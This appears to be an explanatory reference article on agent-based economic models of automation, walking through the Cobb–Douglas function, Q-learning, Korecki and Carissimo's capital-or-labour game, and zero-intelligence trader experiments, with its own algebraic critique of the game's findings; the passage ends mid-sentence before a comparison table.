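# Agent-based economic simulations with learning agents that allocate capital or labour: what they can and cannot show about automation

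## What are these simulations, and what do they ask about automation?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that specifies individual decision-makers (agents) and their rules, then computes the combined result of their actions. Economists have built such models of stock markets, housing booms, firms, labour markets and automation. In the automation models, each agent owns some capital and can do some work, and learns by trial and error which of the two to put into production, and into which kind of production. Agents earn their rewards in capital, which they can save from one round to the next, but they cannot save hours they don't work. Researchers use these models to study whether that difference pushes production towards methods that need few workers.

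### Simulating an economy instead of solving it

Most economic theory relies on equilibrium models. The modeller specifies what each household and firm wants, then solves for a state in which all their plans are compatible. At the equilibrium price, for example, buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell, and nobody has a reason to change their plans. These models usually leave out how the economy would reach that state. Leigh Tesfatsion's *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (2022) points to the demanding case of rational expectations, where people's forecasts at the start must match what the model later produces, so the modeller has to solve for every period at once.

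In an agent-based model, the modeller sets the starting conditions and rules, runs the program and then only observes, rather than solving for the outcome. Tesfatsion compares this to growing a culture in a Petri dish. The simulated economy settles into an equilibrium only if the agents' own behaviour leads to one. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, recommend the method for relaxing the assumptions of standard models.

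In a textbook market, the supply and demand curves cross at one price and one quantity. Axtell and Farmer describe a classroom simulation of a market in which each buyer will pay no more than a private valuation, each seller tries to cover a private cost, and each trade takes place at a random price between the two. The quantity traded is close to the textbook quantity but rarely equal to it, and no two runs give the same price and quantity.

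The equilibrium is a decent approximation here, but it may not be elsewhere. Axtell and Farmer cite work by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) on games with many possible moves or many players, in which one player's gain tends to be another's loss. Players who follow simple learning rules seldom reach an equilibrium in such games, and their play tends to cycle instead. But in games where the simplest rule leads to an equilibrium, the more elaborate rules mostly do too, and a pencil-and-paper calculation may then provide much of what the simulation would.

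A single run establishes what Axtell and Farmer, borrowing a phrase from Newell and Simon, call a "sufficiency theorem": if agents start in these states and behave in this way, then after so many interactions they end up in those states. The same starting point and random numbers always reproduce the same run, so modellers repeat the simulation with fresh random numbers to see how far the result holds. The standard example of a sufficiency theorem is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. Households of two colours live on a grid, and each stays put if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour and moves otherwise. The grid ends up heavily segregated although no household wanted that. Schelling thus established that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but his model cannot be used to determine how much of the segregation in an actual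 city came from preferences and how much from discriminatory lending or housing policy.

Axtell and Farmer distinguish three kinds of agent-based model: purely theoretical models, which illustrate a mechanism; models that reproduce aggregate economic data; and models that use data on individuals to set how each agent behaves. A small simulated economy of learning agents that allocate capital and labour, built without data, is a theoretical model.

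### How capital and labour make output

These simulations need a rule that turns inputs into output. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = M · C^β · L^(1−β)

Y is output, C is capital, and L is labour. A process is one way of turning capital and labour into output, and M is a multiplier for how productive the process is overall. Each process has its own capital elasticity, β, a number between 0 and 1. When capital rises by one per cent, output rises by about β per cent. A process with a high β is capital-intensive.

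With M = 1, β = 0.75, 1,600 units of capital and 100 units of labour, output is 1,600^0.75 (about 253) times 100^0.25 (about 3.16), which is 800. Doubling both inputs doubles output to 1,600, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling only the capital raises output to about 1,345, because the same labour is spread over twice as much capital.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other input held fixed. For capital it is βY/C, here 0.75 × 800 / 1,600 = 0.375. For labour it is (1−β)Y/L, here 0.25 × 800 / 100 = 2. Written out in full, these are βM(L/C)^(1−β) and (1−β)M(C/L)^β. (Readers who check this against Korecki and Carissimo (2025), in *Does Capital Dream of Artificial Labour?*, should know that the two expressions appear there with their labels exchanged.)

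Under competition, each input earns its marginal product. A firm gains by hiring another worker as long as the worker adds more than the wage, and rival firms bid the wage up until that gain is gone. In the example, labour therefore earns 2 per unit, or 200 in all, and capital earns 0.375 per unit, or 600 in all, which together equal the total output of 800. Capital's share is 600/800 = 0.75, which equals β. This holds in general because paying βY/C to each of C units of capital always adds up to βY.

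So β describes both the technology and how the income from it is divided. The division is fixed, so labour receives a quarter of what this process yields however much capital is invested in it. In an economy of such processes, labour's share of total income can fall only if production moves from processes with a low β to processes with a high one. A model of this kind therefore needs more than one process before it can be used to study how income is divided.

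When capital is plentiful, a process with a high β also needs less labour to produce a given output. With 1,600 units of capital, the process above yields 800 units of output from 100 units of labour, whereas a process with β = 0.25 would need about 635 units of labour. With 100 units of capital and 1,600 of labour, the process with β = 0.25 yields 800 and the process above yields only 200.

### How the agents learn

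In these models, agents use reinforcement learning to decide which process gets the capital and which gets the labour. An agent tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually favours the actions that have earned high rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to keep trying actions that look worse in case it has misjudged them. Each time it does, it gives up the reward it could have had from the action it currently favours.

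Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest methods of this kind. The agent keeps a running estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random instead. After receiving a reward r it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

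new Q(a) = Q(a) + α · [r + γ · max Q − Q(a)]

The learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and max Q, the agent's highest current estimate, approximates those rewards. Suppose an agent values "commit capital" at 40 and "commit labour" at 50, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. It tries committing capital and earns 60. The bracket is 60 + 0.5 × 50 − 40 = 45, a tenth of that is 4.5, and the estimate for committing capital rises from 40 to 44.5. The estimate for committing labour is still higher, so the agent will probably go back to it, but a few more good experiences with capital would reverse the ranking.

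This simplified version of Q-learning is "stateless", meaning the agent keeps one estimate per action, whatever the circumstances. In full Q-learning, the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation, so it can learn, for example, that an action works when capital is scarce and fails otherwise.

### One round of the simulation

With these parts in place, the loop is short.

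1. Each agent starts with an endowment of capital and a fixed amount of labour per round.
2. Each agent chooses which resource to commit, and to which process.
3. The program adds up the capital and labour in each process and computes the output.
4. The program divides that output among the agents who contributed to it.
5. Each agent updates its estimate for the action it took.
6. The agents carry their capital into the next round, their labour returns to its fixed amount, and the loop starts again, often for thousands of rounds.

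In an example of the process with five agents and β = 0.75, four commit 400 units of capital each and the fifth commits 100 units of labour. Output is 800, of which each capital provider gets 150 and the worker gets 200. The worker gets more, but if one capital provider switches to committing 100 units of labour, output falls to about 767, each of the two workers gets about 96, and each of the three remaining capital providers gets about 192. The return on an action depends on how many other agents choose it. Because all the agents are learning at the same time, an estimate that was accurate in one round can be badly wrong in the next.

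Step 4 deserves some suspicion. Korecki and Carissimo, for example, wrote into their rules that the fraction β of each process's output goes to those who supplied capital and the rest to those who supplied labour. Competition would produce the same split, but no firm in their game bids for anything.

Details as small as the timing of moves can also change a simulation's results. Axtell and Farmer describe a well-known 1992 simulation in which Nowak and May placed players on a grid to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cooperation survived, in patterns that moved across the grid. A year later Huberman and Glance dropped the assumption that all players update at the same instant, and most of the cooperation collapsed.

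### Where the approach came from

A few economists were simulating individual households and firms in the late 1950s, on computers far too weak for what they had in mind. Schelling first worked out his segregation model by hand, with coins on a chessboard. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. A very simple program that copied its opponent's last move won. Later that decade economists, physicists and computer scientists began meeting at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. According to the institute's online history, *Agent-Based Modeling*, the method grew into a coherent approach out of those meetings. Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in populations of simple programs, took shape in the same years.

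Tesfatsion came to the subject through an article on Axelrod's tournaments, and went to artificial-life conferences in 1992 and 1995. In July 1996 she set up a website for "agent-based economics". Colleagues warned her that theorists would see nothing new in the name, since their models already contained optimising consumers and firms. Within weeks she changed it to agent-based computational economics, which is still in use. Korecki and Carissimo's game comes from the artificial-life side of this field, and they describe capital itself as artificially alive.

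### The question about automation

If capital accumulates and labour does not, does production move towards processes that need fewer workers?

The answer is hard to predict because the incentives conflict. Korecki and Carissimo point out that each input, capital or labour, earns most where the other is relatively plentiful. When capital accumulates, labour becomes the scarce input and its pay rises, which should draw agents back to work. But the processes that make the best use of abundant capital have a high β, and these give labour the smallest share of their output.

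The simple allocation games have no employers and no unemployment, so they can't estimate how many people will lose their jobs. An agent who stops supplying labour in such a game has chosen to supply capital instead, which resembles being laid off only loosely, if at all. To estimate job losses, a modeller would need to know which tasks machines can take over, whether customers will buy the extra output, and how quickly workers find other employment.

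The labour needed per unit of output can fall a lot without putting anyone out of work. In the earlier process with β = 0.75, if capital grows sixteenfold, from 1,600 to 25,600 units, while labour stays at 100, output rises from 800 to 6,400. Each unit of output then takes an eighth of the labour it took before, but the same people are still working, and labour's marginal product has risen from 2 to 16.

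## How does the capital-or-labour game work, and what did it find?

Korecki and Carissimo published the capital-or-labour game in October 2025, in the proceedings of an artificial life conference. They built it to study how production changes when agents can save capital but not labour. In their simulations, processes with a higher β produced more on average and had a smaller share of agents working. They interpret this as an effect of growing automation.

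### What the game assumes about labour and capital

The paper starts from the fact that a person has limited time and energy. It calls the two combined "timenergy", a word from a 2023 book by the writer David McKerracher. The book, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Timenergy*, defines the word as large blocks of time, routinely available through the week, in which people have the energy to build something of value for themselves or their communities. Korecki and Carissimo treat labour as the part of this timenergy that someone commits to economic production, counted in units such as hours.

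In the capital-or-labour game, an agent's labour has an upper limit, set by the body for a person and by the mechanics for a machine. Agents also cannot store labour, although people can save a limited amount of energy by resting. Capital has no such limit. The purpose of labour is always to gain more capital, and production turns capital and labour into new capital.

This view of capital comes from an earlier, purely conceptual paper. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) defines Capital (with an upper-case C) as "a historical agential system", consisting of value expressed in numbers and of whatever tries to maximise it. In the paper's reinforcement learning terms, an agent of capital, which can be a person, a company, a nation or an AI program, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives units of capital as its reward. Its goal is to maximise the discounted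 sum of present and future rewards. The agents in the 2025 game learn from the same kind of reward.

Carissimo and Korecki consider Capital more artificially intelligent the more economic decisions come from optimising a quantity, rather than from things people cannot put a number on, such as their ethical values. Agents in the game only optimise their capital rewards, apart from an occasional random move, so the simulated economy counts as artificially intelligent by definition.

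### One round, worked by hand

Every agent starts with 100 units of capital and 100 units of labour. In each round it chooses one process and commits either its capital or its labour to it, but not both. An agent that invests therefore can't work in that round, whereas a person with savings in a pension fund can still go to work.

The program calculates each process's output Y using the Cobb–Douglas function, with the multiplier M set to 1 for all processes. The capital providers divide their share, βY, in proportion to what each committed, and the labourers divide the rest in the same way. Korecki and Carissimo assume that the market buys every unit at a price of 1, so output turns directly into capital for the agents. A process that attracts only capital or only labour produces nothing, so the agents who chose it earn nothing.

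Suppose ten agents all choose a process with β = 0.7 in the first round. If six commit capital and four commit labour, the process has 600 units of capital and 400 of labour. Output is 600^0.7 × 400^0.3, or about 531. The capital providers split 70 per cent of that, about 372, and get 62 each. The labourers split the remaining 159 and get 40 each. Other divisions of the ten agents give these results:

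| Capital providers | Labourers | Output | Each capital provider earns | Each labourer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 531 | 62 | 40 |
| 7 | 3 | 543 | 54 | 54 |
| 8 | 2 | 528 | 46 | 79 |
| 9 | 1 | 466 | 36 | 140 |

With six capital providers and four labourers, a labourer who switched to capital would earn 54 instead of 40. With seven capital providers and three labourers, everyone earns 54 and nobody gains by switching, because a capital provider who switched would earn 40 and a labourer who switched would earn 46.

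In a process with β = 0.3, the mirror image of this one, three capital providers and seven labourers would each earn 54. So neither resource has an overall advantage at the start of the game, which is presumably what Korecki and Carissimo mean by the "theoretical symmetry" of their model. The symmetry ends once agents begin to save. An agent with 300 units of capital earns three times as much from committing it as an agent with 100 units in the same process, but both would earn the same from their labour.

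### Which process would each side prefer?

Before running any simulations, Korecki and Carissimo use marginal products to work out where an agent would want to put a small amount of capital or labour. Each earns more where the other is relatively plentiful.

The two sides also tend to prefer different values of β. When a process has equal amounts of capital and labour, the marginal product of capital is β and that of labour is 1−β. If every process from β = 0.1 to β = 0.9 had equal amounts of both, someone investing capital would choose 0.9 and a labourer would choose 0.1. But if they all did this, nobody would earn anything, because a process needs both inputs. Korecki and Carissimo call this a coordination problem. The agents have to solve it without communicating or having a model of what the others will do.

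A high β isn't always best, even for capital. When labour is abundant, capital does best in a process that uses labour heavily. With 20 units of labour for every unit of capital, the marginal product of capital peaks at roughly 2.5, when β is about 0.33, and is only about 1.2 at β = 0.9. The paper gives the ratio as "1:20 Labour to Capital", but its explanation refers to plentiful labour, and the result holds only if the ratio is reversed.

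The paper swaps the marginal-product formulas for capital and labour, so as printed they imply that the return on capital rises as more capital arrives. This error doesn't affect the game, because its rules split each process's output among the agents in a way that agrees with the correct formulas.

### The experiments

Korecki and Carissimo ran the game with populations of 4 to 1,024 agents, doubling the number each time. Some runs had a single process and others had between 2 and 256. For the single process, they tried nine evenly spaced values of β from 0.1 to 0.9. For several processes, they drew nine random sets of values from the same range.

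The agents used stateless Q-learning, with one estimate for each combination of process and resource. An agent facing 256 processes therefore had 512 possible actions. Korecki and Carissimo tried ten values each of the learning rate α (from 0.01 to 1), the discount factor γ (from 0 to 0.99) and the exploration rate ε (from 0 to 0.1). They ran each simulation for 5,000 steps and repeated it four times. If they combined every setting with every other, they ran almost three million simulations.

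They report three main measures.

Average production is output averaged over all processes and all steps.

Capital strength is a score for how capital-intensive the most productive process was, compared with the others available in that run. The formula is (β* − βmin)/(βmax − βmin), where β* belongs to the process that produced the most. If the available values were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and the process with 0.4 produced the most, capital strength would be 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A score of 1 means that the most capital-intensive process came first. (The paper describes the measure as the distance from the highest β, but the formula gives the distance from the lowest.)

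The labour ratio is the average number of labourers divided by the total number of agents, but in the heatmap caption Korecki and Carissimo define it as labourers divided by capital providers. With three labourers and seven capital providers, the first definition gives 0.30 and the second gives 0.43. The two ratios always rise and fall together, so the inconsistency doesn't change the direction of any finding, but it makes the values in the heatmaps hard to interpret.

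### What happened in the simulations

The first result is that individual processes with a higher β had higher average production and a lower labour ratio. Of their results, Korecki and Carissimo connect this one most directly with automation, because a process with a high β can produce the same amount with fewer labourers as long as capital is plentiful.

The second result is that maximum production rose and the labour ratio fell when agents had more processes to choose from. Korecki and Carissimo attribute this to the random draws, because a larger set of processes is more likely to include one with a very high β. The higher of two draws between 0.1 and 0.9 averages about 0.63, while the highest of 256 averages about 0.90. So the agents with many processes usually had a more capital-intensive option available than the agents with few, in addition to any difference in how they chose.

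Capital strength also rose with the number of processes until it reached its maximum. The random draws alone can't explain this, because the score compares the winning process only with the others in the same run, so picking winners at random would give an average score of 0.5 however many processes there were. Production concentrated at the capital-intensive end of the range, but we can't tell from the score whether the agents' learning or the rules of the game caused this.

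Korecki and Carissimo point out that coordination gets harder as processes are added, since capital and labour are less likely to end up in the same one by chance. In the most extreme setting, 4 agents choose among 256 processes. If they chose at random, capital and labour would meet in only about one round in 85. Nobody would earn anything in the other rounds, so agents would have very little to learn from until two of them happened to meet.

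Maximum production also rose with the number of agents. Korecki and Carissimo attribute this to the added labour, which they call the "bottleneck" of production. But each additional agent also brings 100 units of capital, so with constant returns to scale some increase was certain.

With the number of processes held fixed, the labour ratio also rose as the population grew. Korecki and Carissimo describe this dependence as strong and interesting, but they don't explain it. It is awkward for their interpretation because, if a low labour ratio is a sign of automation, their larger economies were less automated than their smaller ones, even though they had the same kinds of processes available and produced more. A theory in which accumulated capital draws production away from labour should explain why population size has this effect.

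These results are all averages over the full range of learning settings, which also affected how much the agents produced. Korecki and Carissimo averaged so that the results wouldn't depend on one choice of settings. They present the results as graphs and heatmaps, which show the direction of each effect much more clearly than its size.

### The authors' interpretation

Korecki and Carissimo conclude that labour follows capital because capital can accumulate, whereas labour is lost if nobody uses it. An agent who works can, however, store the proceeds as capital. They borrow the Marxist description of capital as "dead labour", meaning stored past work. In their view, an agent who owns capital can decide where other agents will work, which allows capital to "direct, organize, and exploit" labour.

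The simulation supports only part of this. No agent in the game can tell another what to do. Agents with capital influence the others by making labour better paid in some processes than in others, but the paper's analysis of incentives shows that labourers influence the owners of capital in the same way. The claim that accumulation is responsible is also hard to assess, because none of the reported experiments switches accumulation off. Resetting every agent's capital to 100 after each round would test whether the same pattern still appeared. The ten-agent example gives some reason to think that part of it would, because with β = 0.7 the agents have an incentive to divide into seven capital providers and three labourers in the first round, before anyone has saved anything.

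Interpreting fewer labourers as automation has a similar gap. The paper's title mentions artificial labour, but the game has none. Capital never does a labourer's work, and even a process with β = 0.9 stops completely if nobody supplies labour to it.

The paper's larger claims are philosophical. Korecki and Carissimo regard capital as "artificially alive", because living workers animate what would otherwise be an abstract system of measurement. They compare capital to software and labour to hardware that need not be biological. If machines took over all labour, capital might no longer need living beings, a prospect they associate with the philosopher Nick Land. They end by asking whether life could survive without capital. The simulation wasn't designed to test any of these claims, so someone could accept all its results and still reject the idea that capital is alive in any sense.

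### What the model leaves out

Korecki and Carissimo acknowledge that the game leaves out demand. Agents can always sell everything they produce at the same price, however much there is. They think demand matters to whether capital could ever do without humans, since the value of what capital produces may depend on people wanting it.

In the game, the agents have already decided to take part in the economy. Leisure, companionship, dreaming and unpaid work all need timenergy, but the model leaves them out. A person who could live on investments would gain free time, which might be the main attraction of supplying capital, but in the game unused labour disappears. The agents compare capital and labour only by how much capital each earns.

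The third limitation is statistical. Korecki and Carissimo say that they haven't done an in-depth uncertainty analysis and that four repeats per setting are too few to establish statistical significance. The results varied widely for maximum production but little for the labour ratio and capital strength. The small number of β draws may matter more for the overall trends than random variation between repeats, which is probably not the biggest problem because they averaged over so many learning settings. For each number of processes above one, they describe only nine random sets of β values (nine pairs for two processes).

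The paper gives the address of a public GitHub repository for its code, under Carissimo's account. Nobody else appears to have published a replication or a reply. Korecki and Carissimo (2026) returned to the subject in June with *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*. *The Many-Body Problem* cites the game as an argument that labour gives capital its lifelike properties, and describes data centres as the body of modern AI. It contains no further simulations.

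Korecki and Carissimo now emphasise that automated labour can be copied without limit, because the same program can run on any number of machines. This raises a difficulty for the 2025 model. Each machine can still do only a limited amount of work in an hour, as the game assumes. But if owners of capital can buy more machines, the total supply of labour grows along with capital, and the difference between capital and labour that the game was built to study largely disappears. The game cannot currently represent this because it has no rule that lets agents spend capital on additional labour.

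## Does the shift to capital-intensive production come from learning or from the rules?

The shift comes mostly from the rules. Korecki and Carissimo report in their abstract that "learning agents disproportionately gravitate toward capital-intensive processes", but the rules of their game already imply that output rises with β and that the share of agents working falls, as long as agents move to whichever role pays more. How they find out which role that is doesn't matter. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and is this reference's own, since Korecki and Carissimo don't give one. Agents who choose at random would reproduce the rise in output but not the fall in the number of labourers.

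### Where capital and labour pay the same

Suppose many agents share a single process, each with the same capital c and the same labour τ per round. Under the rules, labourers as a group receive the fraction 1−β of output. At the indifference point, where no agent would earn more by switching roles, all agents earn the same, so the labour ratio (the fraction of agents who are labourers) must also be 1−β.

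In symbols, let n be the number of agents, x the labour ratio and Y the output. Each labourer earns (1−β)Y/(xn) and each capital provider earns βY/((1−x)n). The two are equal when

(1−β)/x = β/(1−x), which gives x = 1−β.

With β = 0.1, nine in ten agents work, and with β = 0.9, one in ten does. The earlier example of ten agents and β = 0.7 had three labourers for the same reason. If the proportion of agents who work rises above 1−β, each labourer earns less and some would earn more by providing capital, so agents who respond to pay bring the proportion back towards 1−β.

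Neither c, τ nor the production function appears in the result. Agents with a million units of capital each would divide themselves between the two groups in the same way as agents with 100. If the game split every process's output equally between the groups, half the agents would work whatever the value of β. So the fall in the labour ratio as β rises, which Korecki and Carissimo interpret as growing automation, follows from the sharing rule.

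On this calculation, resetting everyone's capital to 100 after each round would not change the labour ratio in any process, which counts against the view that capital accumulation causes the shift.

### Which process pays best

Accumulation does matter for the choice between processes. At the indifference point everyone earns the same, so the reward per head, v(β), is just output divided by the number of agents. The process then contains βnc units of capital and (1−β)nτ units of labour. Putting these into the Cobb–Douglas function, with the multiplier at 1 as in the game, gives

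v(β) = β^β · (1−β)^(1−β) · c^β · τ^(1−β)

| β | Reward per head when c = τ | Reward per head when c = 10τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72τ | 0.91τ |
| 0.5 | 0.50τ | 1.58τ |
| 0.9 | 0.72τ | 5.74τ |

When c = τ, as at the start of the game, the two extreme processes tie and the middle one (β = 0.5) does worst, because each agent leaves one of its two resources idle. In a process that depends mainly on capital, nine in ten agents commit capital, so little of what the process needs goes unused. In the middle process, half of the capital and half of the labour sit idle, although the process needs both equally.

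The tie breaks as soon as agents have saved anything. For two mirror-image processes, with elasticities β and 1−β, the ratio of their rewards is (c/τ)^(2β−1), so the more capital-intensive one earns the higher reward whenever capital per head (c) exceeds labour per head (τ). This comparison depends on the units in which the game counts capital and labour. For other pairs, capital may have to grow a little further. For example, a process with β = 0.6 overtakes one with β = 0.1 only when capital per head is about twice labour per head. Beyond a ratio of nine, v(β) rises throughout the range from β = 0.1 to β = 0.9, so the most capital-intensive process available is always the best.

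Korecki and Carissimo are therefore right that accumulation breaks the symmetry of their model. But labourers also gain from the shift to capital-intensive production. When c = 10τ, a labourer at the indifference point earns about six times as much in the process with β = 0.9 as in the one with β = 0.1, even though labour receives only a tenth of the output when β = 0.9.

### Growth without wear

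The paper doesn't mention any loss of capital, so suppose that agents get back what they invest and that it never wears out. Capital per head then grows by v(β) in each round. Treating the rounds as continuous time turns this into the equation dc/dt = v(β). With c and τ both at 100 to begin with, the solution is

c(t) = 100 · [1 + (1−β) · k · t]^(1/(1−β)), where k = β^β · (1−β)^(1−β).

How much capital accumulates depends mostly on the exponent 1/(1−β), which is about 1.1 for β = 0.1, 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9. After 5,000 rounds, the length of Korecki and Carissimo's runs, capital per head is about 8 × 10^5, 1.6 × 10^8 and 4 × 10^27 respectively. Adding up the rounds one at a time lowers the last figure by a few per cent. Even a population confined to β = 0.1 would have ten times as much capital as labour after about eleven rounds, so high-β processes yield more for nearly the whole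 run.

Averages are hard to interpret when the numbers are this far apart. At β = 0.8 the same formula gives about 8 × 10^15, so a run at β = 0.9 ends with roughly 500 billion times as much capital per head. Averaging production over the two runs gives about half the production of the β = 0.9 run. There are only nine sets of β values for each number of processes, so the highest draw can determine the group's average.

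Averaging production over all the learning settings also gives the most weight to those under which agents coordinated best. With β = 0.9, agents who lose a tenth of their reward in every round through bad coordination finish with about a third of the capital they would otherwise have. If they lose half their reward, they finish with about a thousandth. The last rounds also count for far more than the early ones, since with β = 0.9 agents produce half of their total output in the last 7 per cent of the run.

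This would explain why the standard deviations were large for maximum production and small for the labour ratio. The labour ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so no single run can change its average much. Korecki and Carissimo show maximum production on a logarithmic scale, but that doesn't reduce the influence of extreme runs if the runs are averaged first. Medians, or averages of the logarithm of production, would describe a typical run better.

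### What learning can add

With several processes to choose from, the rules no longer determine the outcome. A process needs both inputs, so an agent who moves alone to an empty one earns nothing. If all the agents are in the process with β = 0.1, each does best to stay, even though β = 0.9 would pay all of them six times as much. The same is true of any other process once all the agents are in it. A game with 256 processes therefore has at least 256 outcomes in which no agent gains by moving alone. The formula for v(β) ranks these outcomes but doesn't predict which one the agents will reach.

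To escape a poor process, agents have to move together and in the right proportions. Take c = 10τ again, with everyone earning 0.91τ in the process with β = 0.1. If one capital provider and one labourer move to the empty process with β = 0.9, they produce 7.94τ. The capital provider gets 7.15τ, but the labourer gets only 0.79τ, less than before. The labourer has reason to go back, and the capital provider would then earn nothing. If two capital providers and one labourer move, they produce 14.8τ, the labourer gets 1.48τ and the capital providers get 6.67τ each. All three have reason to stay, and others have reason to join them.

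Agents in the game can't arrange to switch processes together. They do so only if enough of them happen to experiment at the same time, or early on, while they are still correcting their initial estimates. Korecki and Carissimo draw these estimates at random between 0 and 100, so each agent starts with arbitrary preferences. Many agents can therefore join the same process early by chance, and they may stay in it long after their savings have made another process more rewarding. Learning thus affects which self-sustaining outcome the agents reach, and it could lead them to a worse one.

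The calculation does not explain Korecki and Carissimo's finding that the labour ratio rose with the number of agents. It gives a ratio of 1−β for any large population. Small populations can differ because agents come in whole numbers, but for capital-intensive processes this should make the ratio fall as the population grows. With four agents and β = 0.9, for example, at least one agent must work to produce any output, so the labour ratio is 0.25 instead of 0.1.

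Unequal holdings are one candidate. So far every agent has had the same capital, but an agent with more capital earns more by investing and no more by working, so an early gap can keep widening. For example, ten agents might share a process with β = 0.7, with one owning 9,100 units of capital and the other nine owning 100 each. If each owned the average of 1,000, three would work. With the unequal holdings, a poor agent earns about 150 by working and would earn about 34 by investing, so all nine poor agents work and the labour ratio is 0.9.

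Wealth can become more concentrated in a large population. At least one agent has to supply capital, so the labour ratio in a productive group of four can't exceed 0.75, whereas among 1,024 agents it could reach 0.999. None of the three measures that Korecki and Carissimo report describes how capital was distributed, so it is unknown whether wealth did become concentrated in the larger populations. Plotting the richest agents' share of capital against population size would test this.

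### Traders who choose at random

A standard way for economists to separate the effect of rules from the effect of intelligence is to remove the intelligence. The best-known example concerns the double auction, a market in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an ask. Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way soon arrive near the equilibrium price, although each knows only their own costs or valuations. That result could have come from the traders' intelligence or from the auction's rules.

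Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and offers. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that they wrote the program, a single line of code, because students in a university course on program trading wanted to compete against one by their teacher. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its valuation. The programs had no memory and didn't try to maximise anything.

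Their markets were about 99 per cent efficient, meaning they achieved that share of the greatest possible total gain from trade. Markets of human traders did no better. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

They also tested programs without the limit on losses, which could buy above their valuation and sell below their cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the average efficiency, in per cent, for five markets with different supply and demand:

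| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders do well because a buyer with a high valuation bids higher on average and so tends to trade early, usually with a low-cost seller. The auction therefore favours efficient trades even though no trader is looking for them. Repeated bidding also helps, since Sunder's lower limit for the expected efficiency of random traders rises from 50 per cent if the auction ends after one round of bids to 81 per cent if it continues.

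Random choice had also served as a test outside auctions. Sunder cites the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that consumers who pick at random from everything they can afford still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, so a budget limit alone is enough to produce a downward-sloping demand curve.

### What the critics found

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Later researchers have accepted much of the efficiency result but questioned the claim about prices and what counts as a rule.

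Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when the supply and demand curves aren't mirror images, and that a probability calculation predicts how far. When they gave the traders an elementary form of learning, the simulated markets came significantly closer to the human data.

Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, asked why the random traders' prices seemed to converge. In an ordinary session, the buyers with the highest valuations and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and then leave. Those who remain can agree only on prices near equilibrium, so the range of prices narrows even if everyone trades foolishly. Brewer and colleagues removed this effect by immediately passing each used valuation or cost to another trader, which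 kept supply and demand constant. With students as traders, prices still converged. In the opening phase of one session, the variance of prices fell from 85.5 over the first hundred trades to 6.5 over the last 93. With random traders, the variance stayed high and constant over about 1.5 million trades.

The capital-or-labour game resembles this refreshed market because labour returns to its full amount every round and nobody leaves. The agents' options don't narrow as the game goes on, so random agents would never drift towards the indifference point.

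Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object to the limit on losses. Gode and Sunder call it a budget constraint, which the market enforces. But a market can only stop buyers from spending more money than they have, not from paying more than a good is worth to them, because nobody else knows what that is. Enforcing such a rule would require interrogating buyers about their valuations and confiscating any extra cash. Refusing a bad deal is the trader's own choice, and efficiency drops when random traders are allowed to make losses. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the traders' own rationality, in this weak form, is necessary for the result.

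The objection also applies to the calculation for the capital-or-labour game. The sharing rule sets the indifference point at 1−β, but no rule makes the agents move to it. They reach it only if they prefer higher pay, and that preference is a property of the agents, though a modest one. "It comes from the rules" is shorthand for the claim that almost any agents who respond to pay would produce the result.

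Recent experiments with AI traders suggest that better learners don't necessarily move a market closer to its equilibrium. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with large language models from early 2026. The smallest of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini, ended with an efficiency of 0.91. The larger GPT-5.4 did not exceed 0.67 in any round, because its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time and often failed to close a deal. Struski and colleagues didn't design the study to test the effect of model size, and they used only one supply and demand schedule.

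In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) did the reverse, keeping the AI traders and their payoffs fixed and changing only the rules of exchange. Average efficiency ranged from 56.4 per cent, when buyers and sellers bargained in random pairs, to 88.6 per cent, when a central mechanism collected and matched all the bids. But the ranking of the rules depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100 per cent under central matching and 35.2 per cent in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction.

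### What a random run of the game would settle

Korecki and Carissimo don't report a random-choice baseline. It would be easy to produce one by setting the exploration rate ε to 1, which removes the effect of learning without changing anything else.

The outcome is predictable for a large population. Agents would pick each resource half the time, so the labour ratio would be 0.5 for every β. Reward per head would average about ½ · c^β · τ^(1−β), and capital would grow accordingly. The table compares this with agents who stay at the indifference point, for a single process after 5,000 rounds without wear:

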